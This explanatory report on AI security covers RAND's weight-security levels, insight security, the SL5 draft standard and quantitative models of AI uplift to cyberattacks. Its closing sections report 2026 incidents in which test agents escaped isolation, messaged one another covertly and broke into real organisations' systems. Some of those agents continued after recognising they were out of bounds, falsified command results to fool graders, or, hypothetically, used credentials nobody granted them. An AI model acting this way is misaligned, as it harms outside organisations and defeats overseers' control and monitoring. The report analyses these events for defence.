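The limit on outgoing data works because model weights are so large. If the hardware let out one megabyte per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days of continuous transfer. That gives the company time to notice, even if the thief has got past every password.

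The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed over how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, and others called this unnecessary or impractical. Some experts called the limit on outgoing data extremely useful, while others said it would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

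### Protecting ideas as well as weights

A limit on outgoing data is much less useful against someone stealing an idea. A two-page description of a new training method could pass through the same one-megabyte connection in well under a second, and an employee could remember it.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's method to algorithmic insights, defined as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. According to evidence cited in the paper, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold gain each year. A stolen method takes longer to use than a stolen model, but it can improve every model the thief trains later, provided the thief has the computers and engineers to apply it.

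The researchers kept the five grades of attacker and identified 44 attack vectors, six of them new. One new vector is shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen. Another is elicitation, in which an attacker draws information out of an employee through ordinary conversation. The researchers warn that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through a conversation at a party.

Even amateurs could use several routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and compromised open-source software. These attacks work mainly because the defender makes mistakes, so a company can address them without knowing which attacker it faces.

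The five *insight security levels*, ISL1 to ISL5, rely mainly on compartments, which limit how many ideas each person or system can access. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. ISL3 introduces formal compartments, ISL4 separates them with encryption, and at ISL5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. ISL5 also forbids remote work on protected ideas, restricts travel and includes living quarters on site. A company would have to weigh this protection against the harm to its research, since new ideas often come from combining work in different areas.

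A company can choose different levels for the two assets, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its ideas. But the choices are not completely separate, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

The new scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. Twenty experts answered yes or no to whether each vector was feasible, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that most experts thought an attack was possible, even if they expected it to fail more often than not.

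### The draft standard for SL5

RAND's levels are guidance, and Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have begun to turn that level into detailed requirements. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Their first draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff vetting, because a company cannot arrange these in six months unless it started years earlier.

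The draft places all work on protected models inside a network with no outside connections. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the systems that need direct access to the weights. Only tested and digitally signed code can run there, and there is a physical limit on how much data can leave. Larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted storage devices. Only people with the highest of five clearances may enter the surrounding secure area unescorted, and two authorised people must always be present.

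This design avoids one of the hardest problems in RAND's original report, where Nevo and colleagues said that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states. The draft gives priority to a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, so the model doesn't have to answer customers online.

Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor to isolate their memory and verify code, whereas SL5 calls for the AI chip to enforce these protections itself. Commercial chip makers also exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without a government's help. The limit on data transfers could also make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

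The draft covers sabotage as well as theft, which is the concern of RAND's levels. It therefore requires companies to isolate all outside data and screen it for hidden attacks on their models. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker, which is consistent with the poor results of prompt-injection filters against attackers who adapt to them.

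### How close developers are to these levels

Outsiders have few ways to check which security level a company meets. RAND's benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance scheme, so a developer that claims to meet SL3 is reporting its own judgement.

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues wrote that frontier companies had not fully implemented several urgent measures. These included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems (part of SL2) and running insider-threat programmes (part of SL3). Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" measures like those at the lower levels. Their study included security experts, and this cautious wording does not support a claim that developers are protected against states.

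The SL5 draft lists security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI among its contributors. Thiergart and colleagues say that being listed doesn't imply endorsement of everything in the draft. The listing also isn't evidence that either company meets the standard.

A separate RAND study looked at how governments enforce security rules in the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries. It identified four things a regulatory scheme needs: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The security levels could become the requirements, but a company's claim to meet one will be hard to trust until someone independent can inspect the company.

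### How far to trust the grades

The estimates for weight theft come from expert judgement. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six national security officials. Most interviewees commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Each score is a rough average, so it can hide strong disagreement. The experts disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower grades, and more about spying and physical attacks than about ordinary hacking.

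Counting known attacks would not solve this problem. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count would make states look less capable than they are. Known attacks can still correct some errors, and the researchers rejected any opinion that a real attack contradicted. It seems reasonable to use the scores for OC1 to OC3 as rough estimates and to treat those for OC4 and OC5 as informed guesses that may be too low.

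The lowest score can also mislead. Nevo and colleagues call a vector scored 1 "likely infeasible", but a score of 1 covers any chance of success up to 20%. If ten criminal groups independently try a vector with a 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 80%. The researchers acknowledge that many attempts raise the overall risk, but their rule for choosing defences uses the score for a single operation. A company that expects many attackers should therefore consider defences against some vectors that score only 1.

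A powerful attacker may still choose a cheap method. A state that could plant an employee may send a deceptive email first, because it costs less and usually works. A company that builds shielded rooms but neglects its email therefore gains little. RAND's scale allows for this by including in each grade all the abilities of the grades below it, and by making the defences cumulative. The company cannot use the scale to identify who is behind an attack, since a simple email could come from an amateur or a state.

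Cost is also a poor guide to what a state will do because states can reuse what they have already paid for. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has one can use it again for much less, so an operation that uses it need not be very expensive. The OC4 budget makes sense only if the state has already made such investments, because $10 million for 100 people working for a year comes to $100,000 each, with nothing left for equipment.

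Insiders fit the scale worst. A disgruntled researcher may have no money or hacking skill, but can already open files that an outside team would spend months trying to reach. Nevo and colleagues put insiders in OC3 with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar level of investment. They scored each attack vector for the attacker in that grade who would be best at it. The OC3 column therefore combines the strengths of several attackers, and no single attacker need have them all.

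That is acceptable if a company wants to protect itself against all of them, since it needs the combined list of defences anyway, but it is less helpful if the company worries about only one. A start-up with five trusted employees might face criminals and hardly any insider threat, while a large laboratory with good technical security might have the opposite problem. Both would do better to assess an attacker's access separately from money and skill, as in the table of threats to the booking business. SL2, for example, doesn't cover insiders at all, and Nevo and colleagues call them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

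The booking developer can use the grades, but not most of the scores, which concern the theft of weights that the business doesn't hold. A malicious customer fits OC1, and a competitor who hires a professional for a few weeks fits OC2. A criminal syndicate is unlikely to spend $1 million on this target, but it could still include the business in a crude attack that it sends to everyone. It would be sensible to aim for protection against OC2, starting with the paths that an OC1 attacker can complete. One of these runs from a stranger's email to the assistant's unrestricted shell, and it takes perhaps an afternoon's work, without money or inside access.

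## Measuring how much AI helps an attacker

An amateur needs perhaps an afternoon to attack the booking assistant through its email. With an AI model to write and revise the message, the same person might need ten minutes, or might attempt a route that used to require a professional. *Uplift* is the increase in what an attacker can achieve by using AI, and RAND's attacker grades don't measure it.

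*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a project from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, estimated uplift for nine kinds of cyberattack. They range from an amateur (OC1) redirecting a company's invoice payments to a state's top-priority operation (OC5) stealing missile designs. The other seven are data theft, the sale of stolen passwords, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks.

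### From attackers to annual losses

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues calculate the expected harm in dollars:

Expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Analysts first estimate every factor for attackers who gain nothing from AI, which gives a baseline. They then estimate the same factors for attackers with AI of a stated ability. The uplift is the second result divided by the first.

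The probability of success comes from ATT&CK, a catalogue by MITRE that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers. The researchers kept only the tactics whose failure would end the attack, and multiplied their probabilities:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ given s₁) × P(s₃ given s₂) × …

An attacker can't reach the third step without completing the first two, so each probability needs to be conditional only on the step before it. The calculation follows the one path through an event tree on which the attacker succeeds at every branch.

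A tactic can involve more than one technique, and the researchers have three rules for combining the techniques' success rates. Suppose one technique works 40% of the time and another, independently, works 50% of the time. If the attacker needs both (AND), the tactic succeeds 20% of the time. If either is enough and the attacker can try both (OR), it succeeds 70% of the time. If either is enough but the attacker has time or cover for only one (CHOICE), it succeeds at most 50% of the time, and less often if attackers sometimes pick the worse technique.

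### Ransomware against a small company

In one scenario, a criminal group of about ten people (OC3) attacks a company with 75 to 250 employees. The group gets in through an unpatched flaw in the company's public-facing software. It copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands payment, hoping for about $100,000 on average.

Nobody publishes a count of such groups, so the researchers estimated one. They assumed there were 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by a larger operator, and that about 200 of these were groups of ten. If 40% of those 200 attack companies of this size, 40% of the remaining 80 both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of the remaining 32 get in through software flaws, there are about 10 such groups, with a range of 1 to 40. The researchers estimated that each group makes 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500.

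The table gives the baseline probabilities for the steps on which they asked for estimates. The last column follows because no probability can exceed 1.

| Step | Baseline probability | Most that AI could multiply it by |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Run malicious code | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Gain administrator rights | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Reach other computers | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Encrypt the data | 0.80 | 1.25 |
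| Get the ransom paid | 0.30 | 3.3 |

The first five probabilities multiply to 0.109, and all six to 0.033. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would therefore encrypt the data of about 218 companies a year and collect about 66 ransoms, worth $6.6 million at $100,000 each. Companies would also have to pay for recovery, even if they refused to pay the ransom. These counts are slightly too high, because the researchers didn't ask for estimates on steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

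Now suppose, with invented figures, that AI brings in two more groups, raises each group's attempts from 200 to 300, and increases the chance of getting in to 0.75 and of running code to 0.6. The total number of attempts rises by a factor of 1.8, which the researchers call *volume uplift*. The chance that an attempt succeeds rises by a factor of 1.5, which they call *efficacy uplift*. Together, these four modest changes would multiply the number of ransoms by 2.7, to about 177.

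Multiplying best guesses also understates the expected harm when the ranges are lopsided. The best guess for the number of groups is 10, but there could be 30 more and at most 9 fewer. For quantities like this, the researchers use a distribution with the mean:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

With limits of 1 and 40, the mean number of groups is 13.5. The same formula gives a mean of 229 attempts per group. Multiplying the two means raises the yearly total from 2,000 attempts to about 3,100. The researchers therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, which draws repeated random values and which fault tree analysts also use for uncertain inputs.

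### Asking experts what AI would change

No dataset records how often a ransomware group succeeds with a given AI model, so Murray and colleagues used scores on two public benchmarks as a stand-in. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers asked experts to estimate each factor, assuming attackers had an AI model that could solve a particular task and every easier one.

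They invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to do this for the small-company ransomware scenario, and nine accepted. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each person made 50 sets of estimates. After discussing their reasons in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, the experts estimated everything again.

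The process takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They prompted it to answer as five specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and had one human expert look for implausible answers.

Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, so their results can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

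The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and even more when they imagined more capable AI. This is partly because of the limits in the table: AI can at most double the chance of running malicious code, but the number of criminals has no such ceiling. Some experts expected new groups to enter the business. Others replied that the main barrier isn't technical, since LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI model that is good at hacking would help extract payment from a company that has a professional negotiator and a policy of not paying.

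The experts' stated uncertainty also didn't reliably show whose estimates were far from the group's average. An expert further from the average ought to give a wider range, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert estimated that attackers with AI would do three times worse than the baseline on one factor, possibly because they had overlooked the baseline.

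### Results for the nine scenarios

The best AI available when the researchers ran the simulations raised expected harm above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for invoice fraud by amateurs, where the simulated experts cited AI's ability to research victims and write personalized emails. The estimates were even higher for an AI model that could solve every benchmark task.

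In some scenarios the increase came mostly from AI adding attackers, and in others it came mostly from AI making each attack more likely to work or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought that criminals who attacked more often would attract the police. Neither amateurs nor states consistently gained more from AI.

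Expected harm fell only for ransomware against large companies and espionage by a top-tier state. The simulated experts' stated reason was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the researchers also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. If an estimator kept the best guess of 10 ransomware groups but gave a range of 5 to 15, the mean would fall from 13.5 to 10. This drop of about a quarter would come only from the change in the range, so it would not be evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

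These results are for AI as of October 2025. The researchers based the capability level on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks its maker tried, and OpenAI's o3, which had found 12.5% of the flaws in BountyBench. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the results for AI that can solve every task may now be the better guide, although the experts were guessing about systems they had never seen.

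### Real attacks and a controlled trial

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts two attacks that Anthropic investigated. In one of them, in early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to run a data-extortion campaign against 17 organisations in one month. The agent scanned for weak points, stole passwords and data, and wrote ransom notes demanding up to $500,000. The ransomware scenario assumes that a group of ten makes about 17 attempts a month, so this one person matched the group's pace. However, this is a single case, and stealing data is easier than stealing and encrypting it.

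In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used AI for an espionage campaign against targets including government agencies and technology companies. The AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, such as finding vulnerabilities, moving through networks and copying data, with little human oversight.

That percentage measures labour. It doesn't show whether the group would have failed without AI, because a state could have hired more people. If staff time limited the group, handing 80% to 90% of the work to AI would let the same staff run five to ten times as many operations. That would be volume uplift through more attempts per attacker, the factor that never ranked first in the nine scenarios. The campaign is also evidence against the simulated experts' view that AI mostly hinders skilled state hackers, although their espionage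 scenario involved a different method and a single type of target.

Neither case has a comparison group, which a randomised trial can supply. A trial published in February 2026 compared novices doing laboratory biology with and without AI. 5.2% of those with AI completed the work, compared with 6.6% of those without. This is evidence against a very large benefit to beginners from the mid-2025 models tested, but only weak evidence against a moderate benefit, because so few people finished in either group. Researchers would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling from 6.6%.

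The trial can't show how much AI helps cybercriminals either, because a hacker can test code in seconds and paste the error message back into the chat, while a novice in a laboratory has to do the work by hand and may wait days to learn that it failed. Some trials are also impossible to run. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can recruit a top-tier intelligence service and randomly assign AI to half its teams.

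### Benchmarks, linked estimates and the missing baseline

The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* raises several objections that apply to these estimates, including that benchmarks are poor proxies. Jackson and colleagues write that a benchmark is most useful for showing that an ability exists, and is little help in estimating how likely anyone is to use that ability or with what effect.

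Of the nine scenarios, invoice fraud had the largest uplift. It depends on deceiving people by email, but neither benchmark tests deception, so the experts had to use an AI model's skill with code to infer how well it would write deceptive emails.

Converting a score into a level of ability added another error. The OpenAI model had solved five BountyBench tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113. Because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, they treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

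Some workshop participants preferred tests closer to real attacks, such as the cyber ranges of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A cyber range is a simulated network in which an AI agent has to carry out an attack across many connected steps. A cyber range result could replace several guesses, because it shows how often the agent completes every step. It would not show how many criminals want to try or whether the victim pays.

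Another problem is that most current risk models, according to Jackson and colleagues, treat their estimates as independent, even though an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. The ransomware scenario has ten factors, so 45 pairs of factors might be related. Conditional probabilities account for the attacker having completed the previous step, but not for the possibility that the experts have misjudged AI in the same direction at every step.

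Suppose AI has an even chance of raising each of six step probabilities by 20% and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If all six rise, the attack becomes about three times as likely to succeed. The chance of that is 1 in 64 if the changes are independent, but 1 in 2 if the probabilities all rise or stay the same together. Moving together also raises the average increase in the chance of success from 1.8 times to 2.0 times. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by taking all the values in each simulated run from the same expert, which keeps together the estimates of someone who expects AI to help at every step. This doesn't correct errors that all the experts share.

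The baseline will also become harder to measure. Murray and colleagues mostly used figures from the two or three years before criminals widely used AI. As attackers build AI into their ordinary work, often invisibly, researchers will have fewer attacks carried out without AI to count. Jackson and colleagues conclude that researchers may then be able to measure uplift only by recruiting participants and withholding AI from some of them.

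In the threshold paper, Jackson and colleagues warn that comparing each new AI model only with the one before can make a growing danger look acceptable. If ten successive models each raise the expected harm by 10%, every increase looks minor, but the total grows to 2.6 times its original level.

A defender needs the baseline less than an AI company does. The company wants to know how much harm its product would add. The booking developer only needs to know how likely an attack is next year, regardless of how much AI contributes to that likelihood.

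Using simulated experts raises a separate objection, because a language model is estimating the abilities of language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates for eight scenarios, and its own Cybench score helped set the level of AI it was estimating. Any errors it made about those abilities would directly affect the result.

Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions overstate the risk. But their nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, and the method can't include a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. The total could therefore understate the risk from cybercrime as a whole, even if the estimate for each scenario is too high.

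### Thresholds and Bayesian networks

AI companies mostly use words, not numbers, to describe the point at which a model becomes too dangerous. When Jackson and colleagues reviewed these thresholds in January 2026, Microsoft's referred to "meaningful uplift" and Amazon's to "material uplift". But one criterion from Magic, a smaller developer, was a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker would have to spend to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. OpenAI once proposed rating a model high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations, but later dropped the figure.

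Jackson and colleagues propose setting thresholds with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence others. Each variable has a probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. When new evidence arrives about one variable, software recalculates the probabilities of the others.

Here is a small network for the booking business, with invented figures. The developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a cheap AI model can write emails that slip past the assistant's filter. If it can, an amateur's attack succeeds 40% of the time, and if not, 10%. The overall chance of success is:

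0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

The developer then hires a tester, whose attempt gets through. Such a test would succeed 90% of the time if the AI has the ability and 20% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the AI has the ability rises to:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

An amateur's chance of success is now about 0.30. If the developer had decided in advance to disconnect the email plugin when that chance reached 0.25, the test result would mean disconnecting it.

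Murray and colleagues also draw their scenarios as Bayesian networks, but simplified ones that work in one direction, from a benchmark score to a yearly loss. Their method is suited to estimating what one kind of attack costs or choosing which step to block, while the threshold method is suited to deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The threshold method can include the strength of the defences and be updated with each new test. Jackson and colleagues illustrate this method with phishing and do not propose a definitive threshold.

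Bayesian networks have practical limits. A variable with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024, most of which would have to come from experts. An ordinary Bayesian network also can't contain a loop, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. The workshop report recommends building several risk models on different assumptions and comparing the results, as climate scientists do.

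### Publishing numbers that may be wrong

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They published the figures anyway because experts can see precisely where they disagree when estimates are given as numbers. Two people can agree that AI helps ransomware groups "significantly" while one means a 20% increase and the other means a tenfold increase.

Numerical forecasts also have the advantage that they can be checked against later events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that damage will rise tenfold. If yearly losses stay flat, the forecasters know they have to review their work. This check can catch an error that large, but the records are too poor to reveal a small one. For the ransomware scenario, the average payment in 2024 was about $30,000 in one source, which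 covers LockBit's affiliates, and about $330,000 in another, which covers companies of the relevant size.

For the most serious attacks, there may be no losses to compare a risk model's predictions with. Jackson and colleagues argue in the workshop report that waiting for the outcomes that would validate a risk model defeats its purpose. They suggest testing parts of the model instead. Researchers could run a trial on a single step, such as gaining administrator rights, and compare the result with the experts' prediction. They could also vary each input to see which ones change the model's output, and concentrate on those.

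The case for publishing the estimates is convincing as long as their error ranges are published with them. Those ranges may still be too narrow. Reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study accepted its method but were certain that it understated its error range, and reactor engineers had a stronger basis for their estimates than nine experts and a language model provide.

Some decisions don't depend on the most uncertain factors. The formula multiplies its factors together, so a safeguard that halves the chance of getting into a network halves the expected harm whether there is one ransomware group or forty, provided the groups don't change their behaviour in response. The booking developer can therefore compare two safeguards without knowing how many people might attack, but would need to estimate that number to decide how much money either safeguard is worth.

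## When the AI system is itself the source of the threat

The threat model for the booking business separates three kinds of attacker from accidents, which nobody intends. An AI agent's behaviour can fit neither category. Suppose the developer asks the assistant to get the test site working by morning, but the assistant's account lacks a permission it needs. The assistant opens the credentials file in its working folder, logs in with a more powerful account and finishes the job. It has acted much as an intruder would, by looking for a way round a restriction and using a password that nobody had given it for this purpose, even though no outsider sent a hostile email and no component broke.

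In July and August 2026, two AI companies and a government institute each reported that agents trying to complete a test had acted against real organisations outside it. Van hamme and colleagues discard any adversary without a credible motive. An analyst following that rule would miss this kind of threat, because they would discard the assistant, whose only aim is to complete its task.

### Models as threat actors

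*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, by nccdavid (2024) of the security company NCC Group, had already argued that a language model can be an asset, a control and a threat actor in the same system. The main rule of its approach, called Models-As-Threat-Actors, is that designers should deny a model access to anything they would not give a threat actor, especially if the model handles text from strangers.

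Suppose a model compares financial records and can read several customers' data, while each customer can see only their own. A customer who manipulates the model can then read the other customers' records. nccdavid wrote that designers can't rely on a model to restrain itself, because its behaviour is probabilistic, and that a second model monitoring the first is too weak to be the main defence.

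Most of the attacks in the paper still need a person to feed the model hostile text. Nobody did that in the 2026 incidents, but the rule applies either way. If the booking assistant can't open the credentials file, it is blocked whether a competitor's email or a difficult task leads it to try.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it had isolated the agents from the internet and run them without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure the models' full ability. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. From 8 July, agents also used that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts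 of the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, obtained credentials and copied private code.

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files; about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Around 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

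Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents could already produce the answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a scoring program to check how they had obtained the answers. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI had not turned on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

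Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. In all the records, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

The investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although it was one of the two models involved. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any.

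OpenAI had several chances to intervene but, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the flaw that had given them administrator rights and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again within a day. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

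### The tests at Anthropic and AISI

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, the earliest from April, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment had left the connection open.

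Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the company was real, and it continued. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 real systems ran. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then talked itself back into the belief that it was in a simulation.
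- An internal research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but also that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The UK's AISI had a similar incident from 25 to 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* counts 19 actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and caused no known harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents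 also showed signs of "potentially deceptive behaviours" and that the severity exceeded what AISI had anticipated.

### One fault tree for all three cases

A single fault tree can describe what happened at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Its top event is an agent under test acting on a real outside system.

```
Agent under test acts on a real outside system
└── AND
    ├── A route out exists
    │   └── OR
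    │       ├── Testers provide internet access
    │       ├── Testers leave access open by mistake
    │       └── Agents break through the barrier
    ├── The agent acts beyond its task
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── It takes a real system for part of the test
    │       └── It recognises the limit and continues
    └── Nobody stops it in time
        └── OR
            ├── Nobody notices
            └── Someone notices but lets the test continue
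```

The tree has twelve minimal cut sets of three events each, so in theory it has no single point of failure. But at AISI the testers provided internet access, so the agents were certain to have a route out. Only the agents' conduct and the testers' response could then prevent the top event.

| Tester | Route out | Conduct | Response | Where the tester puts the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke through | Many recognised the limit and continued | Staff saw early signs and let testing continue | All three branches |
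| Anthropic | Left open by mistake | Two models mostly took real systems for part of the test, and one recognised a real company but continued | Nobody noticed until the July review | Mainly the route out |
| AISI | Provided on purpose | Agents acted against real people and organisations | Staff noticed on the fourth day | Several possible factors, including the test conditions |

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (whether a model acts as its makers intend) as of security. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to operational failure than alignment failure. That description fits the research model, which stopped, better than Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the company was real. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI's technical paper lists five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards,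 the internet access, and the fact that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online.

The testers' changes largely match the branches they blamed. OpenAI is adding two separate layers of network isolation, extending automated monitoring of its models' reasoning, and setting thresholds at which staff must respond to bad behaviour during training. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It plans continuous monitoring, stricter checks on outside suppliers, and more training against going to the lengths that Mythos 5 did. AISI ended the tests it was running.

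Multiplying the probabilities of the three branches would be a mistake, because an agent that persists at an impossible task can affect all of them. At OpenAI, the agents created the route out themselves. They also tried to alter the records of their actions, which could have made them harder to stop. However, METR found that they were trying to fool the scoring program and rarely reasoned about evading people.

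The two reports on the incident seem to differ on how far this tampering got. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR found at least 96 records, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had falsified the result of a command. These were small and obvious tests, and the two organisations may mean different logs. Even so, a monitoring system should read records from somewhere the agent can't write to.

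### Failure rate or adversary

OpenAI observes that such behaviour does not always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident. An analyst who treats it as a safety problem will look for a failure rate, as with a faulty database query, while one who treats it as a security problem will assume there is an adversary and ask what it could do.

The argument for using a failure rate is that the behaviour depends on conditions testers can measure and change. In OpenAI's test, agents were more likely to join the message exchange if their task was harder or they had more room to reason. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and surrounding software of a public product cut the rate at which a model attacked outside infrastructure by more than 99%. Removing the impossible tasks would probably help too, although it would do nothing against a criminal. There is also little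 sign of hostility. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic also saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

But these rates are hard to transfer from one test to another. Agents misbehaved in about 8% of AISI's runs and about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed, a nearly 2,000-fold difference, although Mythos 5 was involved in both. AISI counted failed attempts in tests where it provided internet access, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins across a large, varied set of tests.

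The rate can also change abruptly when agents communicate. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. But among 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% joined in. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this.

The case for modelling AI agents as an adversary is that they search for whatever weaknesses remain. After OpenAI closed one route, the agents found another, as an adaptive human attacker would. OpenAI compares the group's behaviour to a coordinated attack and tells other organisations to prepare for attackers who deliberately use groups of agents this way.

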